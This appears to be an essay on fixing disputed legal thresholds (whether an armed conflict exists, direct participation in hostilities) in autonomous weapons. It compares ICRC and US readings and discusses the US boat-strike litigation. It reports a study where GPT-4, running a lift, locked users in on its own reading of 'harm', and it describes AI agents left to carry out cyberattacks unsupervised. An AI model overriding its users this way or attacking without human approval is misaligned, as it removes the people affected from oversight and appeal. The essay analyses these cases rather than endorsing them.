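# Encoding Contested Legal Thresholds into Autonomous Systems before Deployment

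## What a contested legal threshold is

Some legal categories change what one person may do to another. A soldier may shoot an enemy soldier on sight if their countries are in an armed conflict, but without one, the same shot is ordinarily murder. Governments, courts and scholars disagree about where several of these categories begin. A person applying a disputed category can look at the case, decide, and answer for the decision afterwards. For an autonomous system, somebody has to choose a setting before the case arises, and that setting commits the system to one position in the dispute.

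Suppose an armed group pays an electrician, who belongs to no such group, to assemble roadside bombs in a yard near a road. The group uses the bombs on that road daily, but other people decide where and when to plant each one. A drone has a clear view of him. Competent authorities disagree about whether its operators may attack him, so the answer depends on whose law they apply.

The arrangement has real precedents. Schmitt's *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) described Iraqi civilians who were paid for each bomb they planted against Coalition forces. Many of them belonged to no armed group and were simply trying to make a living. The electrician is one step further removed, since he builds the bombs and others plant them. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) counted membership of an armed group as enough to make a person liable to attack, whatever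 he personally did, so the electrician's case would be easy for American lawyers if he had joined one.

### The law that would decide

The most relevant body of law is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict. It governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight, regardless of who started it. Its central rule on targeting, distinction, is that attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule appears in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) restates it as a duty to tell civilians from combatants "at all times". An attack on a military target that will foreseeably kill civilians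 may still be lawful, subject to further rules on precaution and proportion. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the dispute over the electrician is about that exception.

A separate body of law governs when a state may resort to force at all, for example in self-defence. Human rights law protects people against governments in peacetime and, on most views, still applies in some form during war. It allows lethal force roughly only when nothing less will protect life, and in the electrician's case it would usually favour arrest.

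An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends such weapons, points out that the usual definition includes some old machines, such as the guns that most navies mount on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, and missiles that home in on radio signals. It argues that distinction governs how people use a weapon rather than the weapon itself, and that in a war between uniformed armies much of the work is recognising objects such as tanks. That seems right as far as it goes, but recognition doesn't resolve the electrician's case. Even if a classifier identified bomb assembly without error, somebody would still have to decide beforehand whether a bomb assembler is a target.

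The line between the electrician and a lawful target is a contested threshold. A contested threshold is a legal line that changes what someone may do, and whose position competent authorities dispute even when they agree on the facts. Each defensible interpretation of the line is a reading, which may be held by a state, a court, an institution or a body of scholars. Almost any legal line has a dissenter, so "competent" covers only people who have to apply the law and people whose opinions they take seriously.

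Whether bomb-making counts as direct participation in hostilities is clearly contested. The ICRC reports that the experts it consulted "remained divided" over whether building improvised bombs could sometimes amount to more than general support for a war effort. Bosch (2014), in *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, recounts that the ICRC abandoned its hope of unanimity and that some of the experts wanted their names removed. Krebsbach (2017), writing in a personal capacity in *Totality of the Circumstances*, complained that the ICRC's analysis gives "inordinate" weight to humanitarian concerns over military necessity.

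### Four kinds of doubt

People who say that a case is "unclear" may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ.

Factual uncertainty means not knowing what is happening. Suppose the drone's picture were grainy and the man in the yard might be mending a water pump. The operators could fly lower, wait, or ask an informant, and eventually they would know what he was doing.

A legal term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) gives the example of a rule that drivers must have their lights on after dark. The rule is clear at noon and midnight but not at dusk, when even a driver who knows the exact time and light level can't tell whether it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such borderline cases "inquiry resistant" because investigation can't settle them, though it can resolve factual uncertainty.

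Stipulating a boundary does help. No one can say which lost molecule of rubber makes a worn tyre bald, so lawmakers tend to avoid the word "bald", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* observes. They either specify a tread depth or rely on a general ban on careless driving. Treating doubtful cases separately, roughly as a machine does when it refers a case to a human, leaves the same problem, because the word "bald" doesn't determine where the doubtful cases begin or end either.

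Open texture is different from vagueness, though lawyers often use the two terms as synonyms. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann meant by it that even a precise term may one day have to be applied to a case nobody foresaw. Schauer borrows an example from the philosopher J.L. Austin, in which a bird meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. H.L.A. Hart (1961), in *The Concept of Law*, made the idea famous among lawyers with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmakers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and had not considered a child's electric toy car.

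Hart gives two reasons why the rule doesn't settle this case. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. And because they never pictured the toy car, they never decided how much of the park's quiet they would give up for a child's pleasure, so their aim is unsettled as well as their wording. Shapiro and Roberts, a philosopher and a linguist, discuss a passage in which Waismann says that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

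Authorities can disagree even in cases without this strangeness. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. It was an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought that a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that this one was, since Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces. Both courts knew the facts and understood the language. *Law and Language* reconstructs the disagreement as a difference in the weight they gave to two respectable principles: that criminal statutes should apply only to what they unmistakably cover, and that courts should carry out a statute's purpose.

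The electrician's case is like that of the chicken coop. The drone's operators have the facts, and the case is not unforeseen like that of the exploding goldfinch, since the ICRC specifically discusses assembling such bombs in a workshop. Vagueness does play a part, because "direct" has no sharp boundary and that leaves room to argue. But several authorities have taken a position and hold it with some confidence, rather than hesitating as a driver might at dusk.

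None of this proves that the law has no answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that there is virtually always a right answer to a question of legal rights, in which case one side is mistaken. Hart thought that the law sometimes doesn't settle a question and leaves the judge a choice. The definition of a contested threshold doesn't depend on which of them was right. The difference also matters less to an engineer than it seems to, because even if Dworkin was right, nobody can give the engineer the correct answer with an authority that all sides accept.

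### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can decide how much of a law's interpretation to do themselves. A rule fixes its content in advance. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit, under which only the speed matters. A standard, such as a ban on careless driving, leaves its content to whoever applies it, in this case the driver at the time and perhaps a court later.

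Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two as a matter of cost and timing. Rules cost more to write because someone must work out the answers beforehand, while standards cost more to use because each driver and judge must work them out again. It also costs people less to learn what a rule requires, so they are more likely to comply. Rules therefore look best where similar cases recur often, because the drafting cost is spread over many cases.

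Fixing the meaning of a general term makes a rule cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others. Hart wrote that doing so settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He called the extreme version, in which a word keeps one meaning in every rule where it occurs, the jurists' "heaven of concepts". In the law on force, "attack" has different meanings in different rules. In IHL it is any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. The ICRC warns against confusing this with an "armed attack" in the law on resort to force, where the phrase bears on a state's right of self-defence. A software team that gave "attack" a single definition across its whole system would make this mistake.

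Schauer thinks that Hart overstated the point. He argued in 2008 that a legal system may reasonably accept some bad results so that judges, bureaucrats or police officers cannot rewrite a rule on the spot. In *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), he denied that law must have any open texture beyond that of its language. His argument is probably the best one for a fixed setting in a machine, since a tired soldier's sense of what a rule is for may be a worse guide than the rule. But it assumes that someone with the authority to choose the rule did so, which is in doubt where the authorities disagree.

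Hart's example of conduct that suits a rule is killing. So few things outweigh a life that lawmakers can forbid killing outright and list the exceptions in fairly simple terms. War is a harder case, because the exception is very large and people disagree about its boundary. IHL marks part of that boundary with a standard, the phrase "direct part in hostilities". Schmitt notes that the ICRC could have left how direct is direct enough to case-by-case judgement, but preferred more concrete tests, several of which he rejects. Anyone who puts the phrase into a machine, whether as a definition, a training label, a numerical cut-off or a written instruction, faces a similar task. Doing so makes the standard more like a rule, except perhaps where the instruction merely repeats the standard's words, and this is true whether or not the engineer thinks of the work as legal interpretation.

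### Why drafters leave terms open

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why open terms often aren't bad drafting, despite the trouble they cause. Ambiguity helps drafters agree, because those who would never accept each other's meaning can all vote for a word that allows both meanings. It also leaves room to adapt to changes that nobody could predict at the time of drafting.

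Such terms do limited damage where institutions can clarify or correct them. In the United States, agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and legislatures amend provisions that prove unworkable. Higher courts correct lower ones, and precedent binds later judges to earlier decisions. The appeal in *Garner v Burr* settled that a chicken coop on wheels was a vehicle for the purposes of that Act, and a magistrate who still disagreed had to convict.

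States that disagree about targeting have far fewer institutions to settle the question. A commander may face an inquiry or a court martial at home, but no court routinely reviews all states' targeting decisions, and two allies can finish a joint operation still interpreting the law differently. Review also comes late. Hart pointed out that under a standard such as due care, people may learn what the law required of them only when a court rules afterward. A late ruling is tolerable when a careless driver can pay damages, but it does not help an electrician whom the operators should not have killed.

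The methods that developers use to train AI systems on written principles lack comparable safeguards, He and colleagues argue. They had GPT-4, now an old model, run an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. They told the model that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus, and that a couple in the lift wanted to go to the lobby. It locked the couple in to keep them safe, then later let them out on the grounds that confinement now risked doing more harm than good. Each decision rests on a possible reading of "harm", but nobody had chosen either reading beforehand, and the couple had no one to appeal to.

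## Armed conflict and when the law of war applies

The dispute over the electrician arises only if there is an armed conflict. In peacetime he is a criminal suspect, whom the police should normally arrest. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, even while they sleep, so it matters whether a bomb-maker has become something like a fighter. IHL "largely applies only during armed conflicts", according to the ICRC's *Defining armed conflict* (2024), so somebody has to settle whether there is an armed conflict before any other question about targeting.

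There are three possible answers, because lawyers distinguish international conflicts, between states, from non-international ones, in which at least one side is an armed group. Roughly, the answer has these effects:

| | No armed conflict | Non-international | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a member of the other side who threatens nobody at that moment | Murder | Lawful, on most views, if the person's role involves fighting | Lawful for most members of the armed forces |
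| Foreseeable deaths of bystanders | Almost never lawful | Lawful unless excessive compared with the military gain | Lawful unless excessive compared with the military gain |
| A captured fighter | A criminal suspect | A detainee whom the state may try for having fought | A prisoner of war, immune from trial merely for fighting |

### Conflicts between states

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share a few identically worded articles, called common articles. Common Article 2, as reproduced in PreventionWeb's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)*, applies the Conventions to declared wars and to any other armed conflict between states that have joined them, "even if the state of war is not recognized by one of them".

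Neither this article nor common Article 3, its counterpart for conflicts with armed groups, defines "armed conflict". The ICRC's 2024 opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* says this was not an oversight and that the omission helps keep politics out of deciding whether an armed conflict exists. Presumably a government that wanted to escape the Conventions would have looked for a loophole in any definition. The paper treats armed conflict as "a de facto state of hostilities" that needs no declaration or recognition. If so, officials can't create an armed conflict by announcing one or avoid one by denying it.

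Lawyers disagree about how much fighting between states amounts to an armed conflict. Under the ICRC's "first-shot" view, any resort to armed force between states is enough, however brief and even if only one side shoots, except for accidents and acts that no government authorised. In 2010, the use of force committee of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, examined how states had behaved since 1945 and concluded that an armed conflict requires organised forces engaged in fighting of some intensity. By that test, a brief exchange of fire between patrol boats would not be an armed conflict.

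The two views protect different people. Suppose one country shoots down another's aircraft and captures the pilot, and nobody fires again. On the first-shot view, she is a prisoner of war from the moment of capture, with all the protections of the Third Geneva Convention. On the Association's view, she has to rely on peacetime law and her government's diplomats. But the Association's committee took up the question after the United States had claimed to be in a worldwide war on terrorism. It worried that a government that concludes too readily that it is at war can kill people it would otherwise have to arrest. The first-shot view is probably more widely held for conflicts between states.

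The choice of reading could affect which targets a ship with an automatic gun may lawfully attack. Under the first-shot reading, one exchange of fire would make the other navy's warships lawful targets wherever they were. Under the Association's reading, the gun could still fire in self-defence, but the ship could not seek out and attack the rest of the fleet.

### Conflicts with armed groups

Common Article 3 covers armed conflicts "not of an international character". It binds each side to a minimum standard of humane treatment for people who take no active part in the fighting, including a ban on murdering them or taking them hostage. Nobody thinks a single shot is enough to create such a conflict, since a bank robbery involving gunfire would then qualify.

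The standard test comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for crimes against Muslims and Croats. He argued that there had been no armed conflict in his district at the time. In October 1995, the appeals judges ruled that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" within a state between the government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. They added that the law of war then applies throughout the territory a party controls, including places where nobody is fighting.

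Later judgments read the second half of this formula as requiring both intense violence and an organised group. In 2008 the judges who tried Ramush Haradinaj, a commander in the Kosovo Liberation Army, collected the indicators that the tribunal had used for each. For intensity they listed the number and length of clashes, the types of weapons, the quantity and calibre of munitions, the number of people fighting, casualties, destruction, and how many civilians had fled. For organisation they listed a command structure with some discipline, a headquarters, control of territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, and the ability to plan and coordinate operations and to negotiate on behalf of the whole group. They took "protracted" to refer more to the intensity of the violence than to its duration.

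None of these indicators is essential, and the judges assigned them no weights. They still held that the conflict in Kosovo had begun by 22 April 1998. Another panel of the same tribunal, in the 2005 *Limaj* case, had said only that a conflict existed before the end of May. The two findings are compatible, but both came years later, so an officer deciding on 1 May 1998 whether to arrest a man or shoot him could not have relied on either.

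The ICRC still uses both elements. According to Fortin (2024), in *New ICRC Opinion Paper on Legal Classification of Armed Conflict*, the ICRC's 2024 paper sets out how it classifies conflicts, so outsiders can at least see the method. The ICRC's classifications don't bind states.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the United States has applied the category of armed conflict to people whom its coast guard would traditionally have arrested. *Opinion & Order*, by the federal judge Paul Engelmayer (2026), describes how the campaign began. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring that anyone on board be identified. The first strike came on 2 September in the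 Caribbean, and the military later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific. At least 248 people had died by 7 December 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

Trump and Hegseth have both defended the boat strikes as lawful acts of armed conflict with drug cartels, Courthouse News reported. The administration claims that this conflict is a non-international armed conflict. The Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal advocacy group, replies that no cartel comes close to meeting the test for such a conflict with the United States. Its press release, *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes*, calls the administration's claim implausible.

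On organisation the government has something to work with. Some cartels have commanders, heavy weapons and territory, and the judges in *Limaj* held that a group's motive is irrelevant, so trafficking for profit doesn't rule a cartel out. But the test applies to a particular group. The government's legal opinion reportedly refers to "drug cartels" without specifying them, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), and nobody can assess the command structure of an unspecified enemy. (The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU, is suing to obtain the opinion, so it is hardly a neutral source.)

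Intensity is the weaker part of the government's case. The tribunal's indicators measure fighting, and drug overdoses aren't fighting, however many Americans they kill. American forces have done nearly all the known shooting in this campaign. One side's attacks may amount to a non-international conflict if they continue long enough, though the law on this is less settled than it is for conflicts between states. But there was no such series of attacks before 2 September 2025, so this argument can't justify the first one. On the public record the objectors are right, though the government's secret opinion may contain a better argument.

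The first strike also shows how much the classification matters. Harrison (2026) recounts in *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder* that it killed 11 people. Lawmakers who saw the footage described two men clinging to the wreckage, whom the military then killed with another bomb. If there was an armed conflict, the first bomb was arguably lawful and the second was a war crime, because the law of war forbids attacking the shipwrecked; if there was none, both were murder. Harrison criticizes Congress for overlooking this second possibility by debating war crimes.

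### The secret opinion

The government's legal reasoning is in a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, a part of the Justice Department whose opinions generally bind the rest of the executive branch. It is dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, though the lawyers may have given their advice orally before then. Members of Congress have read it, and the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* quotes one senator as saying that it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world". The memorandum reportedly also promises the personnel involved immunity from prosecution.

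The ACLU and other groups sued for the memorandum under the Freedom of Information Act in December 2025. On 30 September 2026, Judge Engelmayer held that the Defense Department had treated it as "its effective law and policy" on the strikes, which made it what American courts call working law. An agency may keep its lawyers' advice private, but it may not keep the law it applies secret by labelling it advice. The government therefore lost two of its grounds for secrecy, the privileges for internal deliberation and lawyer-client communications.

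A third ground, the privilege for communications with the president, is still in dispute. The government could lose it if officials circulated the memorandum beyond the president's close advisers for purposes other than advising the president, so Engelmayer ordered the government to tell him who had read the document. On 27 October he refused to reconsider the order and called the government's objections "baseless". *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reported that the ACLU filed a further brief on 20 November and that the judge had not yet decided whether to release the memorandum. The case is only about disclosure, so no ruling in it decides whether the strikes are lawful or whether an armed conflict exists.

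General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that commanders "rigorously follow" the memorandum. In the September ruling, quoted in ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), the judge observed that a commander could do so without having seen it, if someone had passed on its main conclusions. Similarly, a weapon's software would contain the conclusion that there is an armed conflict but none of the reasoning behind it.

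### A setting that no sensor detects

If an autonomous drone had carried out the boat strikes, its camera could have picked out a fast boat with several outboard engines and bales on the deck. But whether the United States was in an armed conflict with the owner of the bales depends on command structures and months of violence across several countries, none of which the camera could show, so someone would have had to enter the answer before take-off.

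If a drone were deployed against drug boats on the mistaken assumption that an armed conflict existed, no later step would correct the mistake. Each strike would be murder, even if the drone recognised boats perfectly, kept well away from fishing fleets and complied with every IHL rule about bystanders. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because engineers test a classifier by comparing its output with labelled examples, and the label "drug boat" can be accurate whether or not there is an armed conflict.

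The setting also needs a separate value for each opponent, and probably for each place, because a country may be fighting a neighbour and a rebel group at home while it is at peace with everyone else. Lawyers dispute how far a conflict with an armed group extends to its members abroad. A drone that crossed a border with the wrong value would apply the law of one conflict to people who had no part in it.

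There are good reasons to let the system determine whether an armed conflict exists, but the case law provides a limited basis for building one that can. The answer depends on the facts rather than on what a government says, and a fixed value can go out of date. Several of the *Haradinaj* indicators are counts, which a classifier could take as inputs. However, the tribunal gave no weights or cut-offs, and there are few decided cases to learn from. The judges also had years to hear evidence about events that were already over, while a deployed system would have to assess events as they happened.

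A worse problem is that the system's own attacks would count as evidence of armed conflict. The boat campaign has used military weapons in dozens of strikes and killed at least 248 people. A classifier that added up violence regardless of who was shooting might report a fairly intense conflict, and its confidence would rise with each strike. The same program would have had much less evidence before the first strike, when the answer mattered most.

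A system should probably never infer that a conflict has begun. It could reasonably compare its war-or-peace setting with outside information and alert a human when the two seem inconsistent. Letting it switch itself from war to peace is less dangerous, because a weapon wrongly set to peace can still be used in self-defence. But an enemy might fake a lull, and the mistake would put troops who were relying on the weapon at risk. It would be better for the system to suspend attacks based on a target's status and refer the matter to someone with authority.

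That person should be a senior official with legal advice, not the operator, who sees one boat and has no more information about the wider conflict than the drone has. The system should record who made the decision, when, which opponent it covers and which written opinion it relies on. This is a modest safeguard. Requiring a written opinion first would have kept a drone on the ground on 2 September 2025, but the opinion that arrived three days later reportedly approved the strikes. People outside the chain of command also need to be able to read the reasoning, and in the boat case they are still in court seeking access to it.

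### How the setting ends

The test for when a conflict ends differs from the test for when it begins. The judges in *Tadić* held that the law continues to apply until a general conclusion of peace or, in an internal conflict, a peaceful settlement is reached. The *Haradinaj* judges relied on this rule so that they didn't have to measure how the fighting rose and fell after 22 April 1998. The ICRC puts less weight on agreements, since many conflicts gradually stop without one, and looks for a lasting end to the fighting with no real risk that it will resume.

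Either way, a week without fighting isn't enough to end the conflict. The threshold for ending it differs from the one for starting it, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at one temperature and off at another to avoid constant switching. This keeps the rules stable for soldiers and civilians, but it also means that the power to kill people for their status outlasts the violence that justified it. The problem is worse with unspecified cartels, because it isn't clear who could sign a settlement.

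One remedy is to have the setting lapse after, say, 90 days unless the official who chose it renews it with fresh reasons. Wars don't end on a schedule, and an enemy who learned the date might exploit it, but a lapse would withdraw only the machine's permission to attack people for their status until somebody reconsidered the question. The law would not change, and human soldiers could still fight.

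## Direct participation in hostilities

Suppose there is an armed conflict and the drone belongs to the government fighting the group. The electrician is still a civilian, so the operators may attack him only if he has lost his protection. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians lose that protection only if they take a "direct part in hostilities", and only "for such time" as they do so. Additional Protocol II, which covers some conflicts with armed groups, uses the same words. Neither treaty defines them.

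Some states dispute even the wording. The United States has ratified neither Protocol. Its Department of Defense accepts the principle that civilians who join the fighting lose their protection, but denies that Article 51(3), as drafted, is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Schmitt reports that Israel's government, in a case about targeted killings, conceded that the article was customary except for the words "for such time". In 2006 the Israeli Supreme Court held that those words were customary too.

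### The ICRC's three requirements

Debate over direct participation usually starts from the ICRC's 2009 Interpretive Guidance, which the ICRC acknowledges is not legally binding. Under the Guidance, an act amounts to direct participation only if it meets three requirements together.

The act must be likely to cause enough harm, a requirement the ICRC calls the threshold of harm. Any harm to the other side's military operations or capacity is enough, and the act need not be violent, so a civilian who clears the enemy's mines or taps its high command's telephones meets the requirement. If the act is unlikely to cause military harm, it must be likely to cause death, injury or destruction. Shelling a village therefore qualifies, but cutting off its electricity doesn't unless that also hampers an army.

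The act must also have a belligerent nexus, meaning its purpose is to support one side by harming the other. Bank robbers who shoot at the police in wartime do not meet this requirement, and neither do villagers who fight off soldiers trying to loot or rape. The ICRC looks at the purpose of the act rather than the person's state of mind, so someone insurgents force to fight can still lose protection, but a driver who does not know his van contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection.

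Most of the dispute concerns the remaining requirement, direct causation. The ICRC takes it to mean that the act brings about the harm "in one causal step", as firing a rifle or planting a bomb does. The ICRC excludes work that only builds up a side's capacity to fight, such as weapons research, arms production, finance, food supply and general training, even if the army couldn't fight without it. It argues that a looser test, such as whether an act materially helped to cause harm, would cover the whole war effort and expose much of the population to attack.

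On its own, the one-step rule would exclude most of the people who carry out a drone strike, because only a few of them do anything that causes harm by itself. The ICRC therefore also counts an act that is "an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes harm. This includes the acts of people who mark the target and radio operators who pass on orders. A lookout at an ambush also counts, even if he is one of several and the ambush would have succeeded without him.

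### The electrician under the ICRC's test

In the ICRC's view, planting a bomb directly causes harm, but assembling and storing it in a workshop does not, even though that work may lead to an explosion through an unbroken chain of events. Under this view, the electrician appears to be protected.

The integral-part rule could still apply to him, because the ICRC treats preparing weapons as direct participation when the preparation is for a specific hostile act. In its example, people who load bombs onto an aircraft for an attack in an area of hostilities take a direct part, even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew will choose the target in flight. Moving the same bombs from a factory to a storehouse is only general preparation.

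So the electrician's protection depends on whether the bomb on his bench is for a particular operation, even though other people will choose the spot. He is in the same position as the loaders if the group has ordered it for tomorrow's convoy, but closer to a factory worker if he is adding to the group's general stock. The ICRC says that preparing "a general campaign of unspecified operations" isn't direct participation, and daily bombing at times and places that others have yet to choose fits that description fairly well. On the facts given, the ICRC's reading protects him, though one intercepted call about a convoy could change the answer.

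The ICRC treats closeness in time or space only as an indication of direct causation. A civilian who cooks for fighters during a battle participates in hostilities only indirectly, while someone who lays a mine directly causes the harm even if it explodes weeks later.

### The American approach

The Department of Defense's Manual lists considerations that "may be relevant", without weighting them or making any of them a requirement. They include how much harm the act does, how near it is to the fighting, its purpose, its importance to the war effort, and whether soldiers traditionally do such work. Under the Manual, direct participation extends to acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. Krebsbach prefers the American approach but asks what "sustain" means here and how broadly it can be read.

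Direct participation may extend quite far under the Manual. One consideration is whether a civilian's act is worth at least as much to the war effort as acts commonly regarded as direct participation. The Manual supports this with a 1989 memorandum by W. Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, who thought that the civilians on the wartime atomic bomb project had been liable to attack because their work was so important. The ICRC, by contrast, classes scientific research as indirect participation unless it is part of a specific operation.

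The Manual's examples of what "generally" counts as direct participation include assembling weapons such as improvised bombs "in close geographic or temporal proximity to their use". Either kind of proximity is enough, so the example covers building a bomb in a yard near the road where it will be used, or building one that will go off tomorrow. The electrician meets both conditions. Workers in a munitions factory far from military operations generally don't participate directly. The assembly example also mentions people who supply weapons and ammunition. On its own, it could mean that they lose protection wherever they are, but a later passage applies the proximity condition to them too.

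American lawyers may have another basis for treating the electrician as a lawful target. He has not joined the armed group, but the Department of Defense also recognises functional members, who belong to a group in practice without ever joining it. The signs include following the leaders' directions and doing work that a regular army would give to its combat or support troops. A man who regularly builds bombs for the group does much the same work as an army's ordnance technicians. If he is so integrated into the group that its hostile intent can be attributed to him, he is liable to attack as a member, whether or not bomb assembly is direct participation. Being paid by the bomb and free to refuse the work would presumably be evidence that he is not that integrated.

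### Schmitt's objections

Schmitt, who took part in the ICRC's expert meetings, thinks "one causal step" can't be taken literally. A civilian who gathers intelligence on a battlefield is plainly participating, yet other people may have to combine his report with others, analyse it and send it to the troops before it has any effect. Schmitt would drop the phrase and ask only whether an act is integral to the harm, even when no group is carrying out a coordinated operation. Bomb assembly passes his test because it is integral to attacks "almost certain to occur in the near future and relatively nearby".

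He also argues on practical grounds that the workshop may be the only place where an army can stop insurgents, because they plant bombs in secret. He says that few states would refrain from attacking because assembly was not "direct enough", and that nearly all the experts who had military experience, or who served governments involved in combat, counted assembly as direct participation. This is good evidence of how such governments will read the law, but weaker evidence that their reading is right, since those governments had the most to gain from a wide reading.

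The ICRC's reasons, given a year earlier, answer part of this criticism. Its treatment of bomb loaders shows that it doesn't count causal steps literally when there is a specific operation. It fears that without one, attackers would be guessing. Schmitt's own test depends on matters of degree such as "relatively nearby". He would protect a worker in a distant factory even if a truck took the ammunition straight to the front. That worker differs from the electrician mainly in distance and in what he knows about the coming attack.

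Schmitt is right that the phrase is bad, but the ICRC's worry about loosening the test is still valid. Their positions on the electrician are closer than they sound, because both ask whether his bombs are tied to coming attacks. They disagree about whether a predictable pattern is a close enough tie.

### Five cases compared

The two approaches give the same answer in some cases and not in others:

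| Does this civilian take a direct part? | ICRC | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout for an ambush | Yes | Yes |
| Assembler of roadside bombs | No, unless the bomb is for a specific operation | Yes, if close in time or place to the bomb's use |
| Ammunition driver | Yes, when delivering to an active firing position; no, between a factory and a port | Yes, when delivering to the front line; probably not far from the fighting |
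| Voluntary human shield | Yes, if physically obstructing troops; no, if the obstacle is only a legal one | Possibly in both situations, according to a 2007 naval handbook |
| Remote cyber volunteer | Yes, if the attack hampers military operations; no, if it only disrupts civilian websites | Probably similar, on the Manual's general considerations |

An ammunition truck is a lawful target on either approach, so the classification decides whether the driver's death counts against the attack. The Department of Defense cites the case of Hamdan, who at the time of his capture was driving towards a battle in Afghanistan with two surface-to-air missiles in his vehicle. In 2007 a military commission held that he had participated directly, relying on how close he was to the fighting in both time and space. (A court later reversed the decision on other grounds.)

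Human shields are more contentious. The ICRC counts people who crowd onto a bridge as direct participants because they can physically stop infantry. It doesn't count people who sit on the roof of an arms depot, because they can't stop a bomb. They only make an air strike harder to justify, since their deaths count as civilian harm. Schmitt considers this the weakest example the ICRC could have chosen. He argues that troops could remove the people from the bridge, whereas enough volunteers on the roof could make it unlawful to attack the depot. The Israeli Supreme Court has held that people who freely shield a terrorist organisation out of support for it take a direct part. The ICRC replies in effect that shields would pose no legal obstacle unless the law protected them, which is somewhat circular, since the critics deny that it does.

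### How long the loss of protection lasts

Under the ICRC's interpretation, a civilian loses protection from attack during each specific act of participation, including the journey there and back, and regains it once he puts the weapon away and resumes other activities. Critics call this the revolving door, because he can lose and regain protection repeatedly. The Department of Defense rejects it because a "farmer by day, guerilla by night" would be safer than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack in his sleep. Under the American approach, a civilian with a pattern of participation remains a target between acts. He regains protection if he stops for good, and cases in between depend on their facts.

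The ICRC calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of IHL. A civilian at home poses no military threat at that moment, and even repeated participation doesn't reliably predict what he will do next. Soldiers also cannot reliably tell which civilians fought last week.

For organised groups, however, the ICRC accepts the critics' point. A person with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in an armed group that involves direct participation, is not a civilian while he holds it. He can acquire it before his first attack if the group has recruited, trained and equipped him to fight. Recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and people who only make weapons outside specific operations don't have such a function. So on the ICRC's reading, joining the group wouldn't by itself make the electrician a target.

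Krebsbach objects that this is lopsided, because an enemy may attack a regular army's supply troops at any time but not the people who do the same work for insurgents. He would consider all the circumstances and ask whether someone does what a member of a state's armed forces would ordinarily do. The ICRC compares the insurgents' helpers to the civilian contractors who accompany regular armies, who also keep their protection from attack. The comparison is fair for a hired cook but less convincing for someone who lives under the group's command.

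The two approaches also differ on how a member leaves the group. The Department of Defense puts the burden on him to show opposing forces clearly that he has left. The ICRC accepts lasting physical distance and a return to civilian life, and resolves doubt in his favour. A fighter who goes home without telling anyone may therefore be a civilian under the ICRC's approach but still a target under the Department of Defense's.

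The ICRC holds that soldiers may not always kill a lawful target. It gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is telephoning target information to an air force. He is participating directly in hostilities, but if his opponents firmly control the area, they may be able to arrest him without extra risk, in which case they should. Schmitt calls this restriction dubious. The electrician's life could depend on it if his yard is in a town that the government controls.

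### When software makes the decisions

The cyber volunteer becomes harder to classify if he hands his decisions to a machine. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, discuss this with the war in Ukraine in mind, where about 300,000 people subscribed to a volunteer hacking force's channel within weeks of its launch in February 2022. They describe three scenarios:

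- A volunteer asks a language model to draft a script that will flood a Russian military system with traffic, edits the script and runs it.
- An AI agent proposes each step of a break-in, and the volunteer approves it before the agent acts.
- The volunteer tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, starts them and walks away. Over hours or days the agents choose the weaknesses, write the attack code and decide when to use it.

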